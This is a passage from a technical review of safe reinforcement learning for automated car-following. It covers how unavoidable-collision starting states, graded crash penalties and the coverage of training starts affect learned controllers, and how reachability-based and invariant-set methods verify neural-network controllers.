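while the weight network tries to maximize it. R(s) is the expected reward from s, C(s) is the expected cost and m is the limit on the cost.

If the cost from a state is below the limit, its weight falls to zero and only the reward counts there. If the limit restricts the policy but can still be met, the weight settles at a positive value. If no policy can meet the limit, C(s) − m is always positive and the weight keeps growing. The policy then lowers the cost as much as it can, even if the reduction is small.

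In the example of the stopped car 40 metres ahead, suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted cost is 0.88 without braking and 0.84 under full braking. Once the weight on cost passes about 3,500, this difference outweighs the 122 points for gentle driving, and full braking becomes the better action. The growing weight is harmless here because it applies only to this state. A single weight shared by all starting states would penalise the follower's crash cost just as heavily from every start.

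In Ma and colleagues' obstacle task, a simulated car trained with this method exceeded the limit on dangerous actions in 8 of 100 test episodes, compared with 47 to 77 for three standard methods. In a second task, a simple robot exceeded the limit in 3 episodes, compared with 52 to 73. The method also collected less reward, with an average return of 7.5 in the first task, compared with 11.0 for the safest standard method.

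A large weight doesn't prove that a state is infeasible, because the weight grows whenever the current policy exceeds the limit, even in states that a better policy could handle. In one recorded episode, moving blocks hemmed the robot in and the weight rose above the value that Ma and colleagues treat as infinite. The robot turned round and waited, the blocks moved away, and the weight fell again. Ma and colleagues' proof that the method finds the best safe policy assumes that training never starts in an infeasible state. For infeasible states, they show only that the weight keeps rising.

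Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that removing unavoidable-collision states from the training starts is not enough. They trained a car to brake for an obstacle, drawing every start from the region where braking at 5 m/s² could prevent a crash. They used a standard training method with one weight for the average over all starts. They then ran the trained car from 10,000 combinations of distance and speed, and the states from which it avoided a crash matched the true region poorly. Unavoidable-collision starts cannot explain the mismatch, since the training included none. Ma and colleagues attribute it to the averaging.

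Where a braking formula exists, there is no need to learn which states are hopeless. Yang and colleagues use a method called feasible policy improvement, which trains the policy towards one goal inside the feasible region and another outside. Inside, it improves the expected reward while a constraint keeps the car from leaving the region. Outside, it ignores the reward and lowers

F = v²/2b − g

which is the stopping distance minus the gap g. F is positive when a crash is unavoidable, and it shows by how many metres the car will fall short of stopping in time.

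This gives the policy guidance that a fixed crash penalty lacks. At 30 m/s and 40 metres from the obstacle, with brakes of 8 m/s², F is 16.25 metres. Full braking keeps F constant, but a tenth of a second without braking raises it to 19.25 metres. The lowest impact speed still possible is √(2bF), so the same delay raises that speed from 16.1 to 17.5 m/s. Training the policy to keep F low therefore trains it to hit the obstacle as slowly as it can.

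Yang and colleagues tracked this process in their braking task by mapping the states from which the policy would avoid a crash at several stages of training. After 10 iterations the region was small, and the car crashed from many high-speed starting states where braking could have prevented it. The region then grew steadily, and after 10,000 iterations it almost filled the largest possible region. They repeated the training with four different safety constraints and saw the same growth each time.

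The early maps also show that a short check can be misleading. With some of the constraints, the policy passed the check on its next step from many states but went on to avoid a crash from far fewer. To find out which states a partly trained policy can handle, a designer has to run it to the end of the episode.

The choice of constraint affects when the car brakes. One constraint requires only that a crash still be avoidable after the next step. Another lets the remaining margin shrink by no more than 10% per step. For a car at 30 m/s with ten metres to spare and brakes of 10 m/s², the first allows three more steps of coasting, while the second requires braking at about 6.6 m/s² immediately. Both can lead to the same safe region, but the second makes the car drive more cautiously.

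The experiment doesn't include a policy trained on the same states with a single goal, so it doesn't show how much the separate goals contribute. It also relies on knowing F exactly. Yang and colleagues had no formula for F for a vehicle that steers around an obstacle, so they trained a network to estimate it alongside the policy. The resulting safe region was close to that of a planner that looks many steps ahead. However, with a learned F, the program may apply the wrong goal near the boundary.

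### Checking generated scenarios

Some programs deliberately generate dangerous traffic to give a controller more practice at emergencies than ordinary driving would. If such a program is rewarded for each crash, it can easily earn reward by creating situations where a crash is unavoidable. It then needs a filter that keeps only the situations where the controller can avoid a crash.

The filter in *ScenePilot* assumes that both cars brake fully, so it can reject survivable scenarios, as an earlier example showed. With two cars in one lane, a more accurate test is to rerun the scenario with the leader moving as before and the follower braking fully from the start. If the follower still crashes, no controller could have prevented the crash. This test takes one extra simulation per scenario, but it works only if the leader's motion does not depend on the follower's.

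The same test can measure how hard a scenario is, as well as whether it is solvable. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 80 metres from a stationary queue, needs 56.25 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for 0.79 seconds before it must brake fully. If the brakes take half a second to act, the controller must command full braking within 0.29 seconds. A designer can sort scenarios by this time and choose a mixture of easy and hard ones.

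A crash can become unavoidable after a safe start, for example if another car cuts in five seconds into an episode. The program therefore has to repeat the test from the moment of the cut-in. If the follower could have avoided the crash only by slowing down earlier, the designer must also decide whether a good driver would have seen the cut-in coming.

The simplest way to filter random starts is rejection sampling, in which the program draws a start, discards it if it fails the test, and draws again. The highway study in the next section also uses this method. With 18% of starts failing, the program needs only about 1.2 draws on average for each start it keeps.

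Rejection sampling also changes which situations the follower practises. In the reset with brakes of 2 m/s², a follower that is 20 m/s faster than a steady leader needs a gap of 100 metres, and no start has a gap that long. Speed differences this large make up 7% of the original draws, and the filter removes all of them. Training then includes no starts with a fast approach, although the controller could handle one from further back. To keep these cases, the program can draw the speeds first and then choose a gap longer than those speeds require.

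### Learning to hit more softly

The strongest reason for keeping some unavoidable-collision states in training is that the driver's actions still affect how severe the crash is. An impact at 16 m/s is far less violent than one at 30 m/s, and a controller that has never trained in such states may behave unpredictably in them.

Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*, trained controllers for emergencies of this kind, with three vehicles in a line. The first brakes as hard as it can. The last does the same after a delay, because the warning reaches it by radio. The learned controller drives the middle vehicle and must avoid hitting the vehicle in front without being hit from behind.

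They measure the harm to each vehicle in a collision by the square of the speed difference at impact, multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the combined mass. The two shares add up to one, so the total harm is the squared speed difference. By this measure, two impacts at 5 m/s do half as much harm as one at 10 m/s. The reward subtracts a multiple of the squared speed difference for each collision. It also penalizes short gaps and jerky braking, and adds a fixed bonus if nobody crashes.

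In the main test, the vehicles start at 20, 18 and 20 m/s. The first and last can brake at 6 m/s² and the middle one at 7 m/s². The middle vehicle can react after 0.5 seconds and the last one after 0.8 seconds. Under full braking, the first stops in 33.3 metres and the last in 49.3 metres, so the two gaps must add up to at least 16 metres for all three to stop without colliding. If both gaps are 7 metres, at least one collision is unavoidable, whatever the middle vehicle does.

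Full braking by the middle vehicle was the most harmful strategy. The middle vehicle brakes earlier and harder than the vehicle behind, which then runs into it. Full braking is always the best way for a single follower with nothing behind it to avoid a crash, but this does not hold for a line of vehicles. Wang and colleagues also compared the learned controllers with an earlier method that calculates the least harmful constant braking rate. Controllers trained with two different learning algorithms both did less harm on average than this method at every total distance tested. A learned controller can vary its braking as the situation develops. In one case, when the first vehicle was pulling away, it accelerated briefly before braking fully.

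When radio delays were longer, both algorithms ended training with lower and almost identical rewards, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the short time left for braking.

They also guard against a badly trained controller. When an emergency begins, their program predicts the harm from using the learned controller and from braking at the best constant rate, then chooses the option with less predicted harm. This safeguard depends on the accuracy of the program's model of the vehicles and its information about their brakes.

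The study supports keeping unavoidable-collision states in training, but only with a reward that distinguishes between impacts. Wang and colleagues did not train a controller with a fixed penalty for comparison, so the case against a fixed penalty still rests on calculation. In the example of the stopped car 40 metres ahead, suppose the penalty grows with the square of the impact speed and reaches 2,000 points at 30 m/s. The total without braking is still −1,633, but the total under full braking improves from −1,686 to −487, so the points for gentle driving no longer affect the choice.

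A graded penalty can also help from starts where a crash is avoidable. At 60 metres, the follower has to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the car at 20.5 m/s, and if it brakes at 7 m/s², it hits at 7.7 m/s. A fixed penalty is almost the same for both attempts, but a graded one is much smaller for the second, so the algorithm can learn to brake harder.

If the penalty depends only on impact speed, though, it is too small to discourage light collisions. On the same scale, the penalty for a collision at 1 m/s is about two points, less than the follower gains from a tenth of a second of gentle driving. The designer can prevent this by adding a fixed penalty for any contact. Wang and colleagues' bonus for a crash-free episode has the same effect.

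Some unavoidable-collision states are not worth keeping in training. Full braking at deceleration b over a gap g lowers the square of the speed by 2bg, so braking reduces the impact more when the gap is larger. At 30 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking from 40 metres cuts the impact speed to 16 m/s, but braking from three metres only cuts it to 29 m/s. Starts just inside the boundary can therefore teach a controller a good deal about making a crash less severe, while the closest starts add crashes to the training data but teach it almost nothing.

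## When training starts are too easy: a highway driving study

Removing the unavoidable-collision states doesn't ensure a good controller. If the remaining starts are all easy, the policy may never have to brake hard during training, and tests that use the same easy starts won't expose the weakness. The main evidence comes from the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, whose 538 avoidable crashes were mentioned earlier. They proved that a rule for following another car is safe, trained two neural networks in a driving simulator called highway-env, and searched for states in which each network broke the rule.

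### The model and its starting condition

The model has two cars in one lane. The leader may change its acceleration at any moment, to any value within the cars' limits. The follower's controller acts at irregular intervals of at most T seconds. Its brakes always achieve a guaranteed deceleration b, and may achieve anything up to a maximum c, which is also the hardest the leader can brake. If the follower obeys the rule, the two cars never collide, however long the trip, provided that the starting gap g satisfies

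g > v²/2b − u²/2c

where v is the follower's speed and u the leader's. In words, the follower must be able to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as possible and the follower's brakes achieve only what is guaranteed. Comparing stopping positions is enough here because b is never greater than c. The condition contains no reaction time because the model lets the controller act at the very first instant.

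The condition describes the starts from which safety is guaranteed, so a crash from an excluded start is certain only if the leader brakes fully. Prebet and colleagues still describe the excluded starts as unavoidable crashes, where no controller can guarantee safety.

The rule tests whether the follower could still stop in time if it began braking at its next decision. The table shows the results for a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, with one decision a second and both cars limited to 5 m/s² of braking and acceleration.

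| Action for the next second | Allowed if the gap is more than |
|---|---|
| Brake fully | 50 m |
| Hold speed | 80 m |
| Accelerate fully | 115 m |

The starting distance is 50 metres. The car travels another 30 metres at constant speed before it begins braking. With the same values, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require a distance of 115 metres.

### The first network

The study began as an entry to a challenge that supplied a written specification, the simulator and some trained networks. The networks did not match the specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate program then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If a car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, choosing "brake" would make it accelerate to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that chooses directly between braking, holding speed and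 accelerating.

They tested it in 1,000 runs that all started inside the guaranteed-safe set, first in the simulator's ordinary traffic and then behind a leader that makes an emergency stop. They repeated both tests with two runtime checks. One brakes whenever the network chooses an action that breaks the rule, and the other removes such actions from the list before the network chooses.

| | Network alone | With forced braking | With a restricted choice |
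|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic: average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Leader makes an emergency stop: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Leader makes an emergency stop: average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

On its own, the network crashed in 996 of the 1,000 runs with a braking leader. The runs with the checks drew their starts from the same set and had no collisions, so these crashes were avoidable. However, the network faced two changes from training at once. The leader braked hard, and the follower's brakes achieved only the guaranteed rate instead of the maximum they had always achieved in training.

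The network would have had a perfect record if it had been tested only in ordinary traffic. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report a similar result in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* for the single-lane network supplied for the challenge. That network never crashed in 50 runs at one decision a second or in another 50 at two, even though they lengthened the runs from 40 to 100 seconds. It also drove slowly, covering less than a kilometre per run on average, and braked to a standstill when it detected no car ahead.

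Prebet and colleagues then ran a verifier, a program that searches the whole guaranteed-safe set for states where the network's choice breaks the rule. In 3.6 hours, it returned 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations that started from these regions produced 3,593 crashes behind a leader making an emergency stop. They also produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented.

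The 538 crashes are more informative than the 996 about the effect of starting states. They occurred with the same network, simulator and leader behaviour as the 1,000 crash-free runs, and only the starts differed.

### What the network did not practise

The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula researchers developed to study congestion. Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior* shows that each car accelerates towards a target speed and brakes only if it exceeds that speed or gets too close to the car ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a target of 25 m/s, 50 metres behind another car also travelling at 20 m/s, slows at only about 0.15 m/s². It would brake at 5 m/s² from that distance only if the car ahead were about 14 m/s slower. Because the car ahead follows the same formula, sudden stops are rare in flowing traffic.

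An event can occur during training and still be too rare to learn from. The challenge's standard training lasted 20,000 one-second steps, or 500 full episodes of 40 seconds. If a leader braked hard in one episode in a thousand, there would be a 61% chance that training never included it. If it happened once, a single crash would hardly change the average reward that training is meant to raise.

The starting states also covered a narrow range. In Farama's published code, the controlled car always begins at 25 m/s on a road with a limit of 30 m/s. The other cars begin at 70% to 80% of the limit, or 21 to 24 m/s, according to Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*. With a single lane, a density setting determines the typical distance between cars, which varies randomly by only 10% either way. The verifier covers every speed from 0 to 40 m/s for both cars and distances of up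 to 200 metres.

With these settings, the follower never starts more than 4 m/s faster than its leader. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², a gap of at least 18.4 metres guarantees safety even for the hardest of these speed combinations. A follower at 40 m/s approaching a stationary car would need 160 metres, but no episode starts in a situation close to that.

Prebet and colleagues suggest that the network failed because, in training, the brakes always worked at full strength, leaders hardly ever braked, and starts came from a small part of the permitted set. They conjecture the third cause because the verifier found many starts from which the network crashed in ordinary traffic. The speeds in the code support this conjecture.

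### The second network

Prebet and colleagues then trained another network and changed several things together.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | The simulator's own | 80% inside the guaranteed-safe set |
| Other cars | Ordinary traffic | 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision |
| Brakes | Guaranteed rate may be below the maximum | Always 5 m/s² |
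| Network size | Two layers of 256 neurons | Two layers of 16 neurons |
| Cars ahead, in the verifier's search | One | One to four |

They made the network smaller because the verifier's running time grows exponentially with size. They also allowed up to 40,000 training steps and kept the best version, which appeared after 22,000.

If the 15% chance of an emergency stop applies to the leader at every decision, the leader starts braking after 6.7 decisions on average, and within the first ten in 80% of episodes. Once it starts, it keeps braking.

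In 1,000 runs behind a leader that made an emergency stop, the second network never crashed. Its average reward of 16.08 was close to the first network's reward with the runtime checks. The verifier nevertheless returned 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from those regions ended in 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking leader.

These totals can't show which network was safer. The second search covered more cars and used different braking assumptions, and the number of regions depends partly on how finely a network divides up the states. A network with one large region of bad decisions would have a lower total than a network with a hundred tiny ones, even if the large region covered more states.

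### No crashes, yet thousands of counterexamples

The test sampled starting states, while the verifier covered all permitted ones. If 1,000 independent runs produce no crash, the crash rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for starts drawn in the same way. Suppose the network crashes from 1% of all permitted states, and the test draws those states on average only once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no crash in 1,000 runs is then about 90%.

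The study's sampling method makes such a blind spot likely. Prebet and colleagues used rejection sampling, which keeps or discards the simulator's starts but cannot add new speeds. They had to thin out the traffic, which lengthens the gaps, so that enough starts lay inside the guaranteed-safe set. Unless they also changed how the simulator draws speeds, which they do not mention, the follower still always began at 25 m/s behind a leader at 21 to 24 m/s. The new starts would then have been safer than the old ones but no more varied in speed.

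A counterexample also does not always lead to a crash. In the example with speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, a network that holds its speed at a gap of 70 metres breaks the rule, which requires 80 metres. If the leader then begins an emergency stop and the follower brakes fully from its next decision on, the follower hits the leader at 10 m/s. If the leader keeps its speed instead, the gap is still 60 metres a second later, and the follower can easily avoid a crash. In simulations run once per region, the second network's counterexamples led to a crash in 44% of cases in ordinary traffic and 79% behind a braking leader.

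The proof therefore requires that the permitted set of starts contain no state from which the follower could be forced into a crash. Training also requires the program to draw starts from all parts of that set. A filter meets only the first requirement.

### Crashes caused by the time step

In 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of its crashes behind a braking leader, the follower still crashed in the simulator when it braked fully instead of using the network's commands. This contradicts the proof, according to which full braking from these states should have prevented a crash.

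The fault lay in the simulator, which moves the cars in small jumps. At each time step, the code first moves a car at its old speed and only then lowers the speed. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step. For a step of h seconds, the errors add up to vh/2 over a complete stop, so the simulated stopping distance is

v²/2b + vh/2

The same happens to the leader, so the gap the follower needs grows by (v − u)h/2. At speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, that is half a metre with ten steps a second and five centimetres with 100. The simulator's standard setting of 15 steps a second, listed in Farama's *Highway*, gives 33 centimetres. Errors this small matter only at the edge of the guaranteed-safe set, but a verifier searches there as thoroughly as anywhere else. Ishihara's simulator probably errs in the other direction.

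Prebet and colleagues reran such cases with finer steps. The braking follower now stopped in time, but the network still crashed in almost all of them. The false alarms make up under 4% of the crashes in ordinary traffic and about 0.5% of those behind a braking leader, too few to change the conclusion about the network. But a designer who trains right up to the boundary should add (v − u)h/2 to the starting gap, or the simulator will produce crashes that no policy can prevent.

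The simulator also occasionally produced speeds outside the range the proof assumes. One of the runtime checks would have switched off then, so Prebet and colleagues had to loosen its limits.

### Which change made the difference

The first network crashed almost every time behind a braking leader, and the second never did. The better starts may not explain the improvement, because the leaders, the brakes, the network's size and the length of training changed too. Training with emergency stops might be enough to explain it, because the test consisted of emergency stops. The change in brakes might also be enough, because only the first network was tested with weaker brakes than it had trained with.

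Ma and colleagues' braking experiment doesn't settle the question either, because they did not vary the starts.

To isolate the effect, one would have to keep the network's size, the brakes and the number of training steps the same, and vary only the starts and the leaders. Three rules for choosing starts would be needed:

- the simulator's own starts
- the same starts, with those outside the guaranteed-safe set removed
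- starts spread evenly over the guaranteed-safe set, including all speeds and the shortest permitted gaps

Comparing the first two rules would show the effect of removing bad starts, and comparing the last two would show the effect of covering more of the good ones. Each rule should be combined with ordinary leaders and with leaders that make emergency stops, because varied starts and braking leaders partly replace each other. A leader that brakes hard in mid-episode puts the follower into the short gaps and high closing speeds that an episode might otherwise have started with. Varied starts may therefore help a great deal with ordinary leaders but only a little with braking ones.

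That makes six combinations. Twenty runs for each would be a reasonable minimum, 120 networks in all, because results can differ widely between identical training runs, as they did with Bo and colleagues' reactor. Every network should be tested from the same starting states, spread over the guaranteed-safe set, with fine time steps and a leader that brakes fully. Verifier results should be compared by the total volume of the counterexample regions, not their number.

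The experiment's 120 searches would take only about nine and a half days on one machine if each took 1.9 hours, as it did for the second network. The code and proofs are public in LS-Lab's *Verified-Neural-Highway-Control* (2025), so the experiment could build on them.

### Coverage in theory

There is a theoretical reason to expect starting states to matter. A learning algorithm improves its policy mainly in the states that training visits. In 2002, Sham Kakade and John Langford showed that the guarantees for such methods depend on how well those states cover the ones a good policy would visit. Later work on policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy step by step towards higher reward, measures the coverage with a distribution mismatch coefficient:

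the largest value, over all states s, of d*(s)/d(s)

Here d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s, and d(s) is the same share for the policy in training. The discount factor γ gives earlier steps more weight in both shares. When the coefficient is large, the best policy spends time in states that training hardly reaches, and the guaranteed rate of learning is lower.

*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) explains how the starts limit this coefficient. If μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and μ₁(s), μ₂(s) and so on are the probabilities of being there one step later, two steps later and so on, then

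d(s) = (1 − γ)(μ₀(s) + γμ₁(s) + γ²μ₂(s) + …)

None of these terms can be negative, so d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ₀(s). The coefficient therefore can't exceed the largest value of d*(s)/((1 − γ)μ₀(s)). That limit is finite as long as every state has some chance of being a starting state.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the best follower spends 2% of its time rapidly approaching a slow leader. If we count all these situations as one state, the limit is 100 when 2% of the starts are in that state and 10,000 when only 0.02% are. If none are, the starts provide no limit, and training depends on whether episodes reach such situations later. In highway-env they seldom do, unless someone makes the leaders brake.

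The argument relies on discounting, or on episodes that keep restarting. The same paper points out that when a policy is judged by its average reward over an endless drive, the starting state eventually stops having an effect, so no choice of starts can limit the coefficient. Some algorithms also depend less on the coefficient. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) cites a proof that natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, converges at a rate independent of the mismatch. It says the same holds for the related trust-region methods when learning involves no approximation or estimation errors, but a neural network trained on a limited number of episodes doesn't meet that condition. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves convergence to the best value for a finite number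 of states, but only if every state keeps receiving weight during training.

These theorems don't apply directly to the highway networks. The challenge's own networks learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, and Prebet and colleagues trained theirs with the supplied scripts. The theorems also concern average performance. If a thousand starting states are equally likely, an average crash rate of 0.1% could mean that the car crashes every time from one state and never from the others, and a verifier would report that state.

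### Moving the starts towards the boundary

If training starts are spread over the whole guaranteed-safe set from the beginning, an untrained policy almost never survives the hardest ones. For example, a car that is travelling at 20 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and makes one decision a second must brake four times in a row to avoid hitting a stationary car just over 40 metres ahead. A policy that picks at random between braking, holding speed and accelerating does this on average once in 81 attempts. The other 80 end in crashes that teach it little about which decision was wrong.

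A curriculum, a planned sequence of increasingly hard tasks, can begin with easier starts. At 5 m/s and just over 2.5 metres from the stationary car, a single decision to brake is enough, and a random policy makes it one time in three. Once the policy has learned that, training can add starts at 10 m/s and just over 10 metres. One second of braking from there leads to a state the policy can already handle, so it has only one new decision to learn. The next starts are at 15 m/s and then 20 m/s, and at each stage the policy has a one in three chance of finding the right new action by luck. This sequence follows the same order as the rounds of the backward reachability calculation, but uses a trained policy instead of the table.

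Carlos Florensa and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for robots in 2017. Training began close to the goal and moved the starts outwards, keeping those from which the current policy sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This needs no formula for the boundary, but without one, a state that is too hard for the current policy can't be distinguished from one where every policy would fail. In car-following the formula is available, so the designer can stop moving the starts outwards exactly where the guaranteed-safe set ends.

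When the leader is moving, a natural measure of difficulty is the margin, which is the starting gap minus the gap that the starting condition requires. Training could begin with margins of at least 60 metres and lower the minimum by ten metres whenever the crash rate from the newest starts falls below a few per cent. Speeds should vary widely at every stage, because otherwise the policy will finish training with short gaps at 25 m/s without ever having approached a queue.

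The easy starts have to stay in the mixture. At speeds of 30 and 20 m/s, braking is the only permitted action at every gap from 50 to 80 metres, so a policy trained only near the boundary could do well by always braking.

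## Proving a trained controller safe from a set of starting states

No matter how widely a designer spreads the training starts, a network can still fail from states that neither training nor testing sampled, as both highway networks did. A proof shows that the controller never crashes from any state in a chosen set, sampled or not. The claim depends on that set, on what the leader may do, and on how many seconds of driving the proof covers.

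In the earlier example of a follower at 30 m/s behind a leader at a steady 20 m/s, a crash is unavoidable from any gap below 6.25 metres, so no controller can be proved safe for all gaps from 5 to 50 metres. A proof for gaps from 90 to 100 metres may well succeed, but it would show little about how well the controller brakes. Braking at 0.56 m/s² is enough to avoid a crash from 90 metres, so a controller that hardly uses its brakes could pass.

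### Following a box of states round the loop

The usual method is forward reachability, which starts with a box containing every combination of gap and speeds within given ranges. A program calculates the range of accelerations that the network could output anywhere in the box, and from that the range of gaps and speeds that could follow by the next decision. These ranges form a new box, and the program repeats the calculation from there. If none of the boxes, including those covering the time between decisions, includes a gap of zero, the controller is safe from the whole starting box for the period of driving that the calculation covers.

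Each box must contain every state the cars can reach, and it nearly always contains some they can't. So if a box includes a state with zero gap, the result is "unknown" rather than "unsafe", because the cars may be unable to reach that state. To show that the controller is unsafe, the program has to find an actual run that breaks the condition.

The surplus can grow quickly. Suppose a follower is closing on a steady leader at 8 to 10 m/s, and its controller decides once a second, always braking just hard enough to halve the closing speed by the next decision. It therefore brakes at 4 to 5 m/s², and after one second the true closing speed is 4 to 5 m/s. A program that stores only the ranges of closing speed and braking does not record that the harder braking goes with the higher speed. It has to allow for 8 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², and for 10 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², which gives 3 to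 6 m/s. The calculated range is now 3 m/s wide, although the true range has narrowed from 2 m/s to 1 m/s. The calculated range widens by half at every decision, so after ten decisions it is about 115 m/s wide, while the true range is about 2 millimetres per second wide.

One remedy is to keep track of how the braking depends on the closing speed. If the closing speed is 9 + s, where s lies between −1 and 1, then the braking is 4.5 + 0.5s. Subtracting the braking from the closing speed leaves 4.5 + 0.5s, which gives the true range of 4 to 5 m/s. A real network's response isn't linear, so programs have to approximate it or divide it into linear pieces, and the computed range is usually still too wide.

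Another remedy is to split the starting box into smaller ones and follow each separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of programs that verify networks that control physical systems. One program, CROWN-Reach, needed 1,024 boxes and almost an hour to prove that a network keeps a small drone near its target height for five seconds.

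A tool can also complete a proof by covering fewer starting states. JuliaReach could not verify a spacecraft-docking network for the full set of starting states, but did so after its developers halved the range of starting speeds. CORA verified a network that balances a pole on a cart only for a box of starting states with each side cut to 40% of its original length. Both proofs are valid, but the sets were limited by the tools rather than by the abilities of the networks.

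The way a network is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. For a robot that has to drive round an obstacle, the competition used two networks of the same size, one trained on single states, as is usual, and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

Surplus and computing time both build up with every decision, so many results cover only a few seconds. Ten of the competition's twelve benchmarks last ten seconds or less, and its networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons. In earlier work, *POLAR* (2021) shows results on the competition's car-following problem from three programs for 50 decisions, or five seconds, but from a fourth for only three decisions.

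### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

In that problem, the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the leader at 32 to 32.2 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. The leader then slows down at about 2 m/s². The network sets the follower's acceleration ten times a second. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at 30 m/s.

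All four programs in the 2026 competition verified this, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, modeled the network as reacting continuously instead of ten times a second. Verification has become much faster since the early versions of the benchmark. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) verified a network with the same number of layers and neurons, but they had to divide the leader's starting positions into ten slices, each of which took about five or six minutes. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference.

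However, the result is a weak safety claim, because the starting states are far from any boundary. The leader is faster than the follower, so the gap grows at first. With equal brakes and an instant reaction, the follower would need no gap even if the leader braked fully. The shortest gap in the benchmark is 79 metres, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require 47 metres with the cautious values for German motorways used earlier.

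A follower that never brakes would pass the benchmark, so passing doesn't show that a network can brake. If the follower starts 79 metres back and holds 30.2 m/s, the gap after five seconds is still about 67 metres, well above the required 52. It would hit the leader about ten seconds after the start if the leader kept slowing down, but the proof covers only the first five seconds. The benchmark does rule out some bad networks. One that accelerated steadily at 1 m/s² from the shortest gap would break the spacing rule within the five seconds.

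Tran and colleagues also tested harder starts, with gaps of roughly 54 to 60 metres, only a little above the required distance. Each of their four networks broke the spacing rule in some of these runs, although the networks did slow the car and did not necessarily crash. They found no violations at longer gaps, but the proofs for the two largest networks still failed for some of the starting positions, probably because surplus in the calculation has more chances to build up in larger networks.

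An easy and stable problem is useful for comparing programs, and Sasaki and colleagues present the competition as a survey of what the tools can do. But a designer who wants to know whether a cruise controller is safe needs a proof that includes starting states in which the follower is closing fast on the car ahead, and that covers the time until the follower has finished braking.

### Searching for a network's safe starts

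In the main part of their study, Tran and colleagues tried to find the distances and speeds from which one particular network is safe. The network controlled the emergency brake of a simulated car that had detected a stationary vehicle ahead. It was trained by reinforcement learning over 1,000 episodes, in which the car started about 100 metres from the vehicle at 25 to 27.8 m/s. The reward penalised collisions according to their force, as well as stopping too far from the vehicle. In one run, the car started 97.3 metres away at 25.6 m/s and stopped after 8.5 seconds, 1.88 metres from the vehicle.

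The older methods failed here for the reason shown by the closing-speed example. The network chose a brake force, and another small network converted that force and the car's speed into deceleration. The older methods stored the possible forces and speeds as separate sets, so they included combinations of force and speed that the first network would never produce. After only two decisions, the calculated ranges were too wide to prove anything.

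Tran and colleagues used star sets, which describe the car's state and the network's output with the same underlying variables, as s did in the example. Each neuron in their networks passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. Where a neuron's input could have either sign, the program splits the set in two and follows both parts exactly. The number of parts grows, and analyzing 50 decisions took 831 seconds. Enclosing all the parts in one box after each decision reduced this to 104 seconds and added very little surplus.

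Before the search, the researchers excluded starts from which even full braking would fail. They estimated the stopping distance as v²/25, which corresponds to braking at 12.5 m/s², harder than ordinary road cars can brake, so their boundary is optimistic. They then divided the distances from 10 to 100 metres into nine bands and, in each band, raised the top starting speed step by step until the proof failed. The table gives the results for five bands, alongside the highest speed from which full braking would stop the car within the band's shortest distance. They considered no speeds above 35 m/s.

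| Starting distance | Network proved safe up to | Full braking works up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 m/s | 16 m/s |
| 30–40 m | 8 m/s | 27 m/s |
| 50–60 m | 15 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 70–80 m | 21 m/s | 35 m/s |
| 90–100 m | 26 m/s | 35 m/s |

On a chart of distance against speed, the proven starts fill a little under half of the area in which full braking would work. They leave out some of the starts used to train the network, which had speeds of up to 27.8 m/s. The result is an inner approximation of the region of safe starts, although the study describes it as the entire region. The search does not show whether the network would crash from starts above the listed speeds or the method only failed to prove that it wouldn't.

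Each proof covers 50 decisions, or 3.3 seconds, although the network took 8.5 seconds to stop the car in the run described above. The proof shows that throughout those 3.3 seconds, the time to collision stays longer than the time a full stop would take. The car therefore never enters an unavoidable-collision state in that period, because full braking could still prevent a crash. But the car may still be moving at the end, and nothing guarantees that the network will then brake hard enough.

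This early attempt used a stationary obstacle and two state variables. A map of the starting states proven safe is still a good way to state the result, because it shows where a controller is weak, which a single verified box of states can't do.

### Checking one decision from every state

Teuber and colleagues argue that an adaptive cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts, and that a guarantee for a few seconds can't provide that. They avoid the time limit by not tracking the car's motion through time.

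They start from their proof for a steady leader, which gives a controlled invariant set and, for each state in it, the permitted actions that keep the car in the set until the next decision. A program then checks whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the set. If it does, a car that starts in the set never leaves it, because the same result applies at every decision. Surplus cannot build up over time because the check covers only one decision.

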